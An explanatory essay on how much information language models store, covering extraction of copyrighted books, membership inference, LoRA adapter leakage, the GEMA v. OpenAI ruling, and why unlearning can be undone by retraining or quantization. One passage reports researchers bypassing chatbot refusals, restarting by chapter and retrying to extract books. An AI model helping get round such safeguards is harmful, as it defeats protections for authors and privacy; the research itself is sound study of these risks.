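A person and a model that stored the same number of bits would know very different things. Much of what people remember comes from their senses and their own lives, such as a friend's voice, the way to work or where they left their keys. A language model's bits come from text, including computer code, web addresses and details about millions of strangers. A model could store many times more bits than a person and still lack most of what that person remembers, though no one has measured how much the two kinds of knowledge overlap.

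The number of bits also doesn't depend on how useful the knowledge is. A list of a million random ten-digit phone numbers contains 33 million bits, more than the corrected estimate for everything an adult knows about English, even though English is far more useful.

How knowledge is organized also matters. Models trained on one fixed biography per person stored many facts that they couldn't use to answer questions. People, by contrast, can often explain an article's argument long after they have forgotten its wording.

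### A like-for-like experiment

A fairer experiment would give people and models the same new material and the same tests, and score both in bits. Orhan's picture experiment comes closest, but it didn't convert the scores into bits or correct for how easy each picture was to predict.

The invented biographies, with 47.6 bits each besides the name, would work well as material. The experiment could run as follows:

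1. Choose a model that already understands English, since the adults do too, and give both the lists of possible cities, universities and employers.
2. Have the adults read each biography once. Train copies of the model on the same text, with one exposure for some copies and ten or a hundred for others.
3. Ask about each attribute. The adults divide 100 points among the possible answers according to how likely they think each one is, and the model gives its probabilities for the same answers.
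4. Score each response as in the biography experiments, by the number of bits it saves compared with an even guess. A confident mistake gets a negative score.
5. Subtract the average score of adults who haven't read the biographies, and of the model before training.
6. Test again after a delay. Some adults would return a day or a month later, while the model would train on a comparable amount of other text. For scale, Frank estimates that young children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month.

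A 54-word biography takes about 14 seconds to read, so at Landauer's rate an adult would retain about 27 of its 47.6 bits. At the average rate that Banaei and colleagues measured, a model would retain about 2 bits after one exposure. The predicted human figure seems high for random details about a series of strangers, so the experiment would also be a good test of Landauer's rate.

Recognition and free recall could use the same biographies, to check whether the gap depends on the kind of test.

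## What do bit counts say about extracting training data?

A model can reliably reproduce a long training text only if its parameters hold enough bits about that text, so capacity limits how much anyone could extract. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured with random tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, that is less than 0.002 bits per token, so it can't store most of its training text word for word.

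Yet at 1 bit per character, the model's 29 billion bits could hold some 50,000 novels twice as long as *The Great Gatsby*, which has about 271,000 characters in the copy used in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). The low average therefore doesn't protect any particular novel, song or medical record.

### Which texts a model keeps

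Repetition matters most in whether training data can be extracted. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text that contained no duplicates. Models trained on very few passages could complete every one of them from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages no more often than unseen passages, so general knowledge of the language explains those successes.

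Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured in bits how repetition affects memorization. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on questions about invented staff records and planted random eight-digit ID numbers among the answers. Training went through the data three times, so a number that appeared once had three exposures. The last column of the table shows the model's typical chance of producing the whole number, calculated from the bits still missing.

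| Appearances in the data | Exposures | Bits stored (of 26.4) | Chance of producing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

A number that appeared once in the training data left a trace that would help someone recognize it but was nearly useless for extracting it. Extraction became easy when the number appeared sixteen times.

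Language models train on famous passages many times because people keep copying them on the web. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could complete only four short stretches of the book, all widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

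Unusual wording also makes text easier to extract. One of Morris and colleagues' models, with only 20 million parameters, could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from a single token.

### Telling whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference needs far fewer bits than extraction, but a model may not store even that many about a given passage. The 8-billion-parameter model's capacity averages 0.12 bits per 64-token passage. By the minimum-storage formula for recognition tests, that is enough to pick the passage over a new one only about six times in ten.

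Morris and colleagues fitted a law that predicts how well membership inference works as datasets grow. It applies to the simple test that flags texts with a loss below a cutoff. The score, F1, combines the share of training texts that the test catches with the share of flagged texts that really are training texts, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1. The law is:

F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

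Here r is the size of the dataset divided by the model's capacity. The preprint's printed formula inverts this ratio, which would make the score rise to 1 as the dataset grew, although the text correctly describes a fall to 0.5. The constants match the preprint's predictions if r is the number of bits of training data per parameter, counting each token as 15.6 bits, the number needed to identify one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens if all are equally likely.

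They fitted the constants to small models trained on web text, and the curve came within 1 or 2% of those results. They then trained two larger models on datasets chosen to give scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55.

| Parameters | 64-token passages | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
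| 124 million | 13.6 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Morris and colleagues describe the predictions as generally within 1.5 points out of 100, but three of the six are off by about 3, 4 and 9 points. The law still gets the overall pattern right across a twelvefold difference in model size. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as current ones are, the law predicts a score of 0.5.

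That prediction applies to an average passage without duplicates, under a simple test. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so stronger tests compare the model with other models that did or didn't train on the same text.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran such a test, called LiRA, on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each attack they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a large collection of web text, so about half the reference models had trained on any given text. LiRA checks whether the target model's loss on a text looks more like the losses of the reference models that trained on it or of those that didn't.

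With 20 tokens per parameter and one pass through the data, LiRA ranked a training text above a new one between 55% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. The law of Morris and colleagues predicts that a cutoff test would have practically no success at that ratio. The two scores measure different things, but guessing gives 0.5 on both, so a failed cutoff test doesn't prove that a model has kept nothing.

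Repeated passes over the training data made the test more successful. For a 44-million-parameter model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the score from 62% to 74%. For a 140-million-parameter model, the score rose from 57% after one pass to 80% after ten. Texts from late in training were easier to identify than earlier ones, and the most vulnerable texts were often longer.

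These results also suggest that the budget overstates what models keep about a typical text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model that can store 3.6 bits per parameter has 0.18 bits for each token, or about 72 bits for one of these texts, which averaged about 400 tokens. Even 10 bits per text would be enough to recognize nearly all of them. The models probably used most of their capacity for general language patterns, though a better test might find more information about individual texts.

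Hayes and colleagues could identify some training texts that were very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be training data for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

LiRA also takes a lot of compute, because the attacker has to train many models on similar data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated LiRA's effectiveness. A much larger share of the texts it flagged were false alarms when developers had taken standard steps against overfitting and few of the candidate texts were in the training data.

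Testing many texts together is more promising. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from a single text weakens as models train on more data with fewer passes, so newer tests check whether a whole collection was in the training data. If a test ranks a training passage above a new one only 55% of the time, adding up the scores of 100 passages from each group would rank the training group higher about 90% of the time, assuming the scores follow bell curves and the passages are independent. With 1,000 passages, the correct ranking is nearly certain. An author could therefore have good evidence that a developer used a book even if no single page provided it.

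### Extracting whole books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They took overlapping 100-token passages from each book and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand.

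That threshold is strict because a probability of one in a thousand means a codelength of 10 bits for 50 tokens that would normally take about 200 bits, so the model must supply about 95% of the information. On books published after the models' training, the test found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

Most models had memorized hardly anything from most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, could complete only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But it had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost completely. The table shows how much of two books Cooper and colleagues could extract at a stricter threshold of one in a hundred. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is among the authors who sued Meta.

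| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. Larger models usually memorized more, and newer Llama models memorized more than older ones of similar size. Developers' choices also seem to matter. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized 4% and 6%, although it isn't known whether those two had trained on the whole book.

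These percentages depend on how much of the book the model is given as context. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A low score can therefore mean that the test gave the model too little context. For Harry Potter, a few words of the first line were enough for the model to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

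A model with 70 billion parameters has enough space to store most books, so how often each book's text appears in the training data is a likelier explanation for why most can't be extracted. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 252 billion bits. Harry Potter has about 80,000 words, which would take roughly 400,000 bits, or less than two millionths of that capacity. If the average book in Books3 is twice as long as *The Great Gatsby*, the entire collection would take about 108 billion bits, less than half the model's capacity.

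Companies add safeguards to their commercial chatbots to prevent them from reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. Counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1 in their most successful runs. They had to bypass safeguards to begin extracting text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok.

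They also extracted nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude. But most of their attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text, since 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1 kept refusing to continue after the first chapter, which limited what they could extract but doesn't show that the later chapters were missing from its parameters. When they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. Extraction gives a lower bound on memorization, because a safeguard can stop a model from outputting text it has memorized.

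### Memorized lyrics in court

In November 2025, a German court ruled that memorized text inside a model can itself be an illegal copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors, including Herbert Grönemeyer. *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that the two sides disputed whether the models had memorized and reproduced the lyrics, but not whether OpenAI had trained on them. GEMA argued that simple questions were enough to get large parts of the lyrics word for word, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

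The Munich Regional Court ruled that storing the lyrics in the model and showing them to a user both counted as reproduction under copyright law. The law has an exception for text and data mining, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. The court accepted that this exception covers copying texts to assemble training data, but held that it doesn't cover training the model.

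The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, but dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The case is on appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, described the appeal as still open on July 31, 2026. That day the same regional court largely sided with GEMA in a case against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, over six songs including "Forever Young", but that ruling wasn't final either.

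Bit counts matter little to a case like this, because the court asked whether the models contained these particular lyrics. At 1 bit per character, a lyric of 1,500 characters would fit in about 420 parameters, so an average over trillions of tokens doesn't rule out that a model stored it. In two American cases, by contrast, judges found that training can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors who sued in those cases hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

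### What an adapter can give away

People often fine-tune a model on private data, such as medical notes or customer conversations, and share only the resulting adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to some of the model's tables of weights. The correction is the product of two thin tables, one with r columns and the other with r rows, where r is called the rank. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table, rank 1 adds 2,000 trainable parameters and rank 16 adds 32,000.

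Tan and colleagues measured how much adapters can hold with the same random 704-bit sequences that Morris and colleagues used. Adapters start at a disadvantage because the frozen model was trained on ordinary text. Before the adapter was trained, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters needed 1,068 bits to encode one of these sequences, 364 more than the sequence contains. The adapter had to remove those extra bits before any further savings counted as memory.

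The table gives the results for a model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps.

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
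| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. These figures were 14 to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than at the end of training, when they were still rising by 2 to 7% with each doubling of training time. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter after much shorter training.

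Adapters on MLP layers stored 50% more information than adapters of about the same size on attention layers. On the smaller Qwen model, they stored more than four times as much, although that model's attention adapters were sensitive to the training settings.

An adapter can store data even when the model under it hasn't learned a language. At first, a rank-16 adapter on a model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The random model's outputs were so weak that no token could get a probability above about 2%, so the adapter could save at most about half of each token's 11 bits. After Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to scale up the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on a trained model with the same addition.

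A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of random data.

How much private data an adapter stores depends on the kind of training. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to predict each token of a given answer. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Tan and colleagues tested, has the model produce several answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained the same kind of adapter both ways on the staff records, with random two-digit codes planted in one version and the eight-digit numbers in another. With ordinary fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits of the eight-digit numbers, while with GRPO it stored none of either.

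This is because the model can't get a reward for a secret it never guesses. It never produced any of the eight-digit numbers during training. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, it made 1,536 attempts and was right at most ten times. The average codelength of these codes fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, while picking a two-digit number at random would give 6.6 bits.

Reinforcement learning does store answers that the model already produces often. On three-digit addition, which the model mostly got right from the start, ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both reached about 94 to 96% accuracy. Fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. Reinforcement learning was therefore safe in this experiment only because the secrets were hard to guess. The result could be different if the model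 could already partly predict a secret, or if the reward gave partial credit for each correct digit.

### When capacity gives a guarantee

The measured capacities are lower bounds, so they can't guarantee privacy. Someone who wanted to smuggle data out could write it directly into the digits of the parameters. The only guaranteed limit is the size of the model's file. Morris and colleagues prove that the total bits a model stores about its training examples can't exceed the information in its parameters.

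Suppose a company fine-tunes a rank-1 adapter with 12,288 parameters on 10,000 random eight-digit customer numbers and saves it with 16 bits per parameter. The numbers contain about 266,000 bits, but the file has only 197,000, so it must lack at least a quarter of the information. It could hold about 7,400 of the numbers in full. It would hold about 1,100 at the 2.39 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, but that rate is not a guaranteed upper limit.

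The file's size can't protect any one customer, either. If a file contains k bits, seeing it can multiply the chance of guessing a random secret by up to 2ᵏ. An eight-digit number takes 26.6 bits, so even ten 16-bit parameters have room for six such numbers. File size gives a useful guarantee against someone recovering most of the private data when that data is much larger than the file.

Protecting each person requires a limit on how much any single example can affect training. Differential privacy sets this limit by bounding how much changing one example can shift the probabilities of the possible trained models, even in the worst case. The bound holds regardless of how many bits the model can store.

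## What do bit counts say about removing knowledge from a model?

Developers sometimes want to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as a person's private details, the text of a novel or facts that could help someone build a weapon. The surest way is to train a new model without the material, but that costs too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing parameters until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. The model may stop because its parameters no longer contain the information, or because they still contain it but it no longer affects the output.

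*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal with an example. Suppose the World Health Organization was founded in either 1948 or 1949, and nothing else in the model helps to decide which. An unlearning method has removed the fact if the final parameters would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the other year been correct. The mutual information between the parameters and the year is then zero. If the parameters still make 1948 detectably more likely, part of the 1 bit needed to choose between the two years remains.

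### Half a million bits among billions of parameters

Ten thousand facts at 50 bits each come to 500,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fill about 250,000 parameters, or 1/32,000 of a model with 8 billion parameters.

You can't tell from a model's size whether those bits are gone. Unlearning changes the values of the parameters, not their number, so a file that stores each parameter in 16 bits takes up 128 billion bits before and after. The overall loss is hardly more useful. Suppose a test text of a billion tokens includes each fact once, and the model can encode the text in about 4 billion bits. Forgetting all 10,000 facts would add 500,000 bits, or 0.0125%. Unlearning could easily change the loss on the rest of the text by more than that.

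Measuring how far the parameters moved doesn't help either. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a large change may mostly affect parameters the model needs for other things, while a small one may affect exactly those that matter for the unwanted material.

The figure of 250,000 parameters measures how much space the knowledge takes up, but nobody can pick out the 250,000 parameters that hold it and delete them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models didn't divide their facts neatly among layers, and each parameter probably helps to store many facts. To answer a question about someone's birthplace, a model also uses its knowledge of city names and of what a birthplace is, which it needs to answer the same question about other people.

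Some of the unwanted information may also appear in text that the developer wants to keep. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) therefore counts only the information that the unwanted text adds to the rest of the data. If a private letter and a public encyclopedia both give a politician's birthplace, the letter adds nothing about the birthplace, so the model can keep that fact.

### Savings

Psychologists have long known that people can keep traces of things they can't recall. In the early 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and later relearned them. He measured savings, the share of the original effort he avoided when relearning. If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 15 to relearn, the savings are 25%, even if the person couldn't recite any of it before relearning.

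Savings in relearning can last for decades. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of people born in Korea and adopted as children in Sweden or the Netherlands. As adults they had no conscious memory of Korean, but they relearned its sound contrasts faster than people who had never heard the language could learn them. The advantage didn't extend to grammar.

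Plantinga and colleagues tested whether this requires anything special about a young brain by training speech-recognition models on one language and then switching them abruptly to another. After one model was switched from German to French, its accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% it scored when the researchers scrambled its input. Models switched between languages still relearned their first one 14% faster than models with no earlier training on that language learned it.

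*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) looked for savings in relearning single invented facts in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each fact had eight possible answers, so it carried 3 bits. Some copies of the model learned the correct answer, others saw the same names and answers but never together, and a third group learned a wrong answer. Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 other facts before teaching them the correct answers.

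The copies that had learned a fact before relearned it faster. By a rough conversion, their earlier learning cut the number of updates needed by about 18%. Copies that had learned a wrong answer had no such advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain the result. But the forgetting was incomplete. Before relearning, copies that had learned the fact still gave the correct answer odds about 1.5 times as high as copies that hadn't. They still relearned faster after Zhou adjusted for this difference.

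Savings of 18% don't mean that 18% of the bits remained, because the number of updates also depends on the training settings and on how easily the model can use what is left.

### Retraining on other facts

Relearning tests on unlearned models use Ebbinghaus's logic, but retraining a model on a fact also teaches it that fact. Deeb and Roger point out that when a model recovers a fact after some number of steps, nobody knows how many it would have needed if the fact had really been removed. A developer with a single large model usually can't compare copies with different training histories, as Zhou could.

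Deeb and Roger solved this by retraining the model on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and testing it on the others. In one experiment, they applied an unlearning method to the years of 785 major 20th-century events, retrained the model on 628 of them and asked it about the remaining 157. Knowing the year of one event is almost no help in working out the year of an unrelated one, so if the model could then answer, the information must have stayed in its parameters after unlearning.

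They tested three methods on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes unwanted text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Retraining restored accuracy on knowledge from the model's original training to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. The model could still recover the years even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the level of guessing among four answers.

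Recovering 88% of the accuracy can mean recovering a smaller share of the bits. Suppose the original model gets 70% of four-choice questions right and the unlearned model gets 62% after retraining. If wrong answers are spread evenly, those scores amount to 0.64 and 0.44 bits per question, so retraining has recovered about two thirds of the information. The unlearning may have destroyed the other third, or retraining may have failed to bring it out.

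The results were different for facts the model had recently learned. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented people, then applied the same methods. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, which is close to guessing: a model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. After RMU, retraining recovered most of the accuracy. Deeb and Roger suspect that brief extra training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model new facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more effective than it is.

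A failed recovery doesn't prove that the information is gone, so they also tried the test on facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed the answers by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other people's birth years raised it to 83%. They warn that the test could still miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model.

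*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery depends more on whether the retraining text is structured like the forgotten material than on whether it covers the same topic.

### Rounding

Rounding a model's parameters can bring back knowledge it was made to unlearn, without any retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, made models unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then rounded the models' parameters. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

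This happens because unlearning methods move the parameters only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 200. Rounding to 4 bits then leaves values 25 apart, and rounding to 8 bits leaves values about 1.6 apart. If unlearning moves a parameter from 3 to 4, 4-bit rounding turns both numbers into 0, which undoes the change, while 8-bit rounding keeps them different.

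Rounding can't add information about Harry Potter to a model. Any information about the books in the rounded model must therefore have already been in the unlearned model's parameters, so the result is stronger evidence than a relearning test that uses the forgotten text.

Unlearning should lower a model's score to that of a model never trained on the material, which can be well above zero. On questions about the news articles, a model trained on them scored 63.9 out of 100, and a model trained without them scored 33.1. One unlearning method brought the score to zero, where it stayed after rounding, but the model also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep.

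Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This prevented much of the recovery, but in one case the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Newer papers report better results. *KUDA* (2026) found no evident recovery after low-bit rounding, and the method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) lowered accuracy after retraining on three sets of facts, including the years of events. These are improvements, but even if a model passes the known tests, a different test could still reveal the missing bits.

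### Leaving the information out of training

A fact that a model never learned can't remain hidden in it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. They used a public set of biology questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from the final phase. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase, and removed only 5% of that phase's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and they showed no measurable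 loss of general knowledge.

The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid a safeguard added after a model's initial training, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores. The articles didn't contain the missing facts, so they could only bring out knowledge that a model already had.

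A filter probably doesn't have to catch everything, because models store little about a fact they see only a few times, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment. The harder problem is that anyone with enough suitable text can supply the missing information later. The filtered models could use biology facts placed in the prompt, and no safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with relevant text in the prompt. Good text may be expensive to collect, though, as the documents and questions behind this test cost over $200,000 to make.

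Filtering also seems to work less well against tendencies, such as writing insults, than against precise facts that come from a small share of documents. The models were far smaller than leading ones, so it's unclear how well filtering works at larger scales. And once a model is trained, a developer can use filtering to meet a deletion request only by training the model again.

### Copying the outputs into a fresh model

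Distillation trains a student model to give the same probabilities as a teacher model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to keep unwanted knowledge from passing to the student.

Lee and colleagues first showed why changing a model's outputs isn't enough to remove knowledge. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. By codelength, the two models now had equally little knowledge of Korean. But when they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and was trained to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only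 model.

The formerly bilingual model had kept something about Korean that its predictions didn't reveal, so its codelengths understated what its parameters held.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The students again relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than their teachers. A student learns only from its teacher's outputs, so it can't learn knowledge that doesn't affect them. Tiny differences in the teacher's probabilities could in principle pass on some of that knowledge, but the slow relearning suggests that the students picked up little of it.

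The drawback is the cost of training a student from scratch. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues started from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a random one:

starting parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

With α at 0, the student starts as an exact copy of its teacher. A larger α erases more of the old parameters, which makes relearning slower but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest, the method produced a student that resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering has to check every document. That advantage matters less where a filter that needs little computation, like O'Brien and colleagues', works well.

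The method gave weaker results on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters that people use in practice. When Lee and colleagues applied it, the model became harder to retrain on the unwanted knowledge but scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. They blame the small amount of text they used for distillation, equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data. Distillation also works less well when the teacher model is poor. In an experiment on arithmetic, RMU had already damaged the skills that the teacher was supposed to keep, and its student was easier to retrain on the unwanted skills than the other students were.

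### Scoring unlearning in bits

*K-Bench* (2026) notes that unlearning methods that change a model's parameters rely on its answers to test questions as sufficient evidence of what knowledge is left. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) shows mathematically that this evidence can be misleading, because the last stage of a model, which turns its internal activity into words, can become insensitive to an answer that the earlier layers still encode.

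Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure how much information remains in that internal activity about whether a text belonged to the set the model was supposed to forget. The answer is at most 1 bit of information. They train one simple classifier on the original model's activity and another on the unlearned model's, and require the two to agree. They count information available from both models as residual knowledge, and information available only from the original model as unlearned.

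The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a set of facts about invented authors. NPO and SimNPO treat the unwanted text as examples of answers to avoid. The last column gives the accuracy that the residual bits would allow if half the texts came from the forgotten set.

| Method | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Accuracy at telling forgotten texts from others |
|---|---|---|---|
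| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 86% |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 82% |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 79% |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 72% |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 66% |
| Retraining without the texts | – | 0.002 | 53% |

The near-zero score for retraining shows that the classifiers weren't just detecting differences in subject matter. Residual knowledge was also a better predictor than a standard membership-inference test of how well attacks could restore the forgotten material.

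But these figures are imprecise. By Goel and colleagues' definitions, the unlearned and residual bits should add up to the number of bits in the original model, which is the same for every method. The sums range from 0.63 for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, so some of the estimates must be substantially wrong.

RMU's low score is also weak evidence that it removes knowledge. RMU scrambles the internal activity that the classifiers use, and Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge it had supposedly removed. The score is a lower bound, and it measures whether a text was in the forgotten set, not how much of its content remains. A high score, however, does show that unlearning has failed.

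A measure from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, could express the results of relearning tests in bits. It adds up the bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model learns from it, then subtracts the bits needed to encode the same number of new answers with the final model. The difference is how much the model learned from the training data that also helps with new examples. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure with theory and toy models, to tell whether extra training teaches a new ability or brings out one that was already there.

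A bit count might apply to Deeb and Roger's test as follows. At first, an unlearned model can only guess among four answers, so each answer takes 2 bits. After 20 retraining questions, it begins to give the old answers again, and each takes 0.5 bits from then on. The model has learned 20 × 1.5, or 30 bits, from retraining. But the 157 test answers now take 157 × 1.5, or about 236, fewer bits in total. The retraining questions contained nothing about those answers, so the 236 bits must already have been in the parameters. If the facts had been removed, the test answers would still take 2 bits each.

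All of these tests can prove that information remains, but guaranteeing its removal requires an upper limit on how much is left. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) introduced a way to scrub information from the parameters of image-recognition networks and an upper limit that researchers could calculate for them. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) derived limits for a related method that adds noise to the parameters. More noise left less information about the forgotten data but increased the network's errors on everything else.

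## What do bit counts say about future capabilities?

Landauer hoped that an estimate of human memory would help people plan intelligent machines. He asked, "What sort of storage and retrieval capacities will computers need to mimic human performance?" In 1988, Merkle gave an optimistic answer based on Landauer's estimate of about a billion bits. He thought engineers could build a device with a person's skills "with little more hardware than we now have" if they knew how to organize it.

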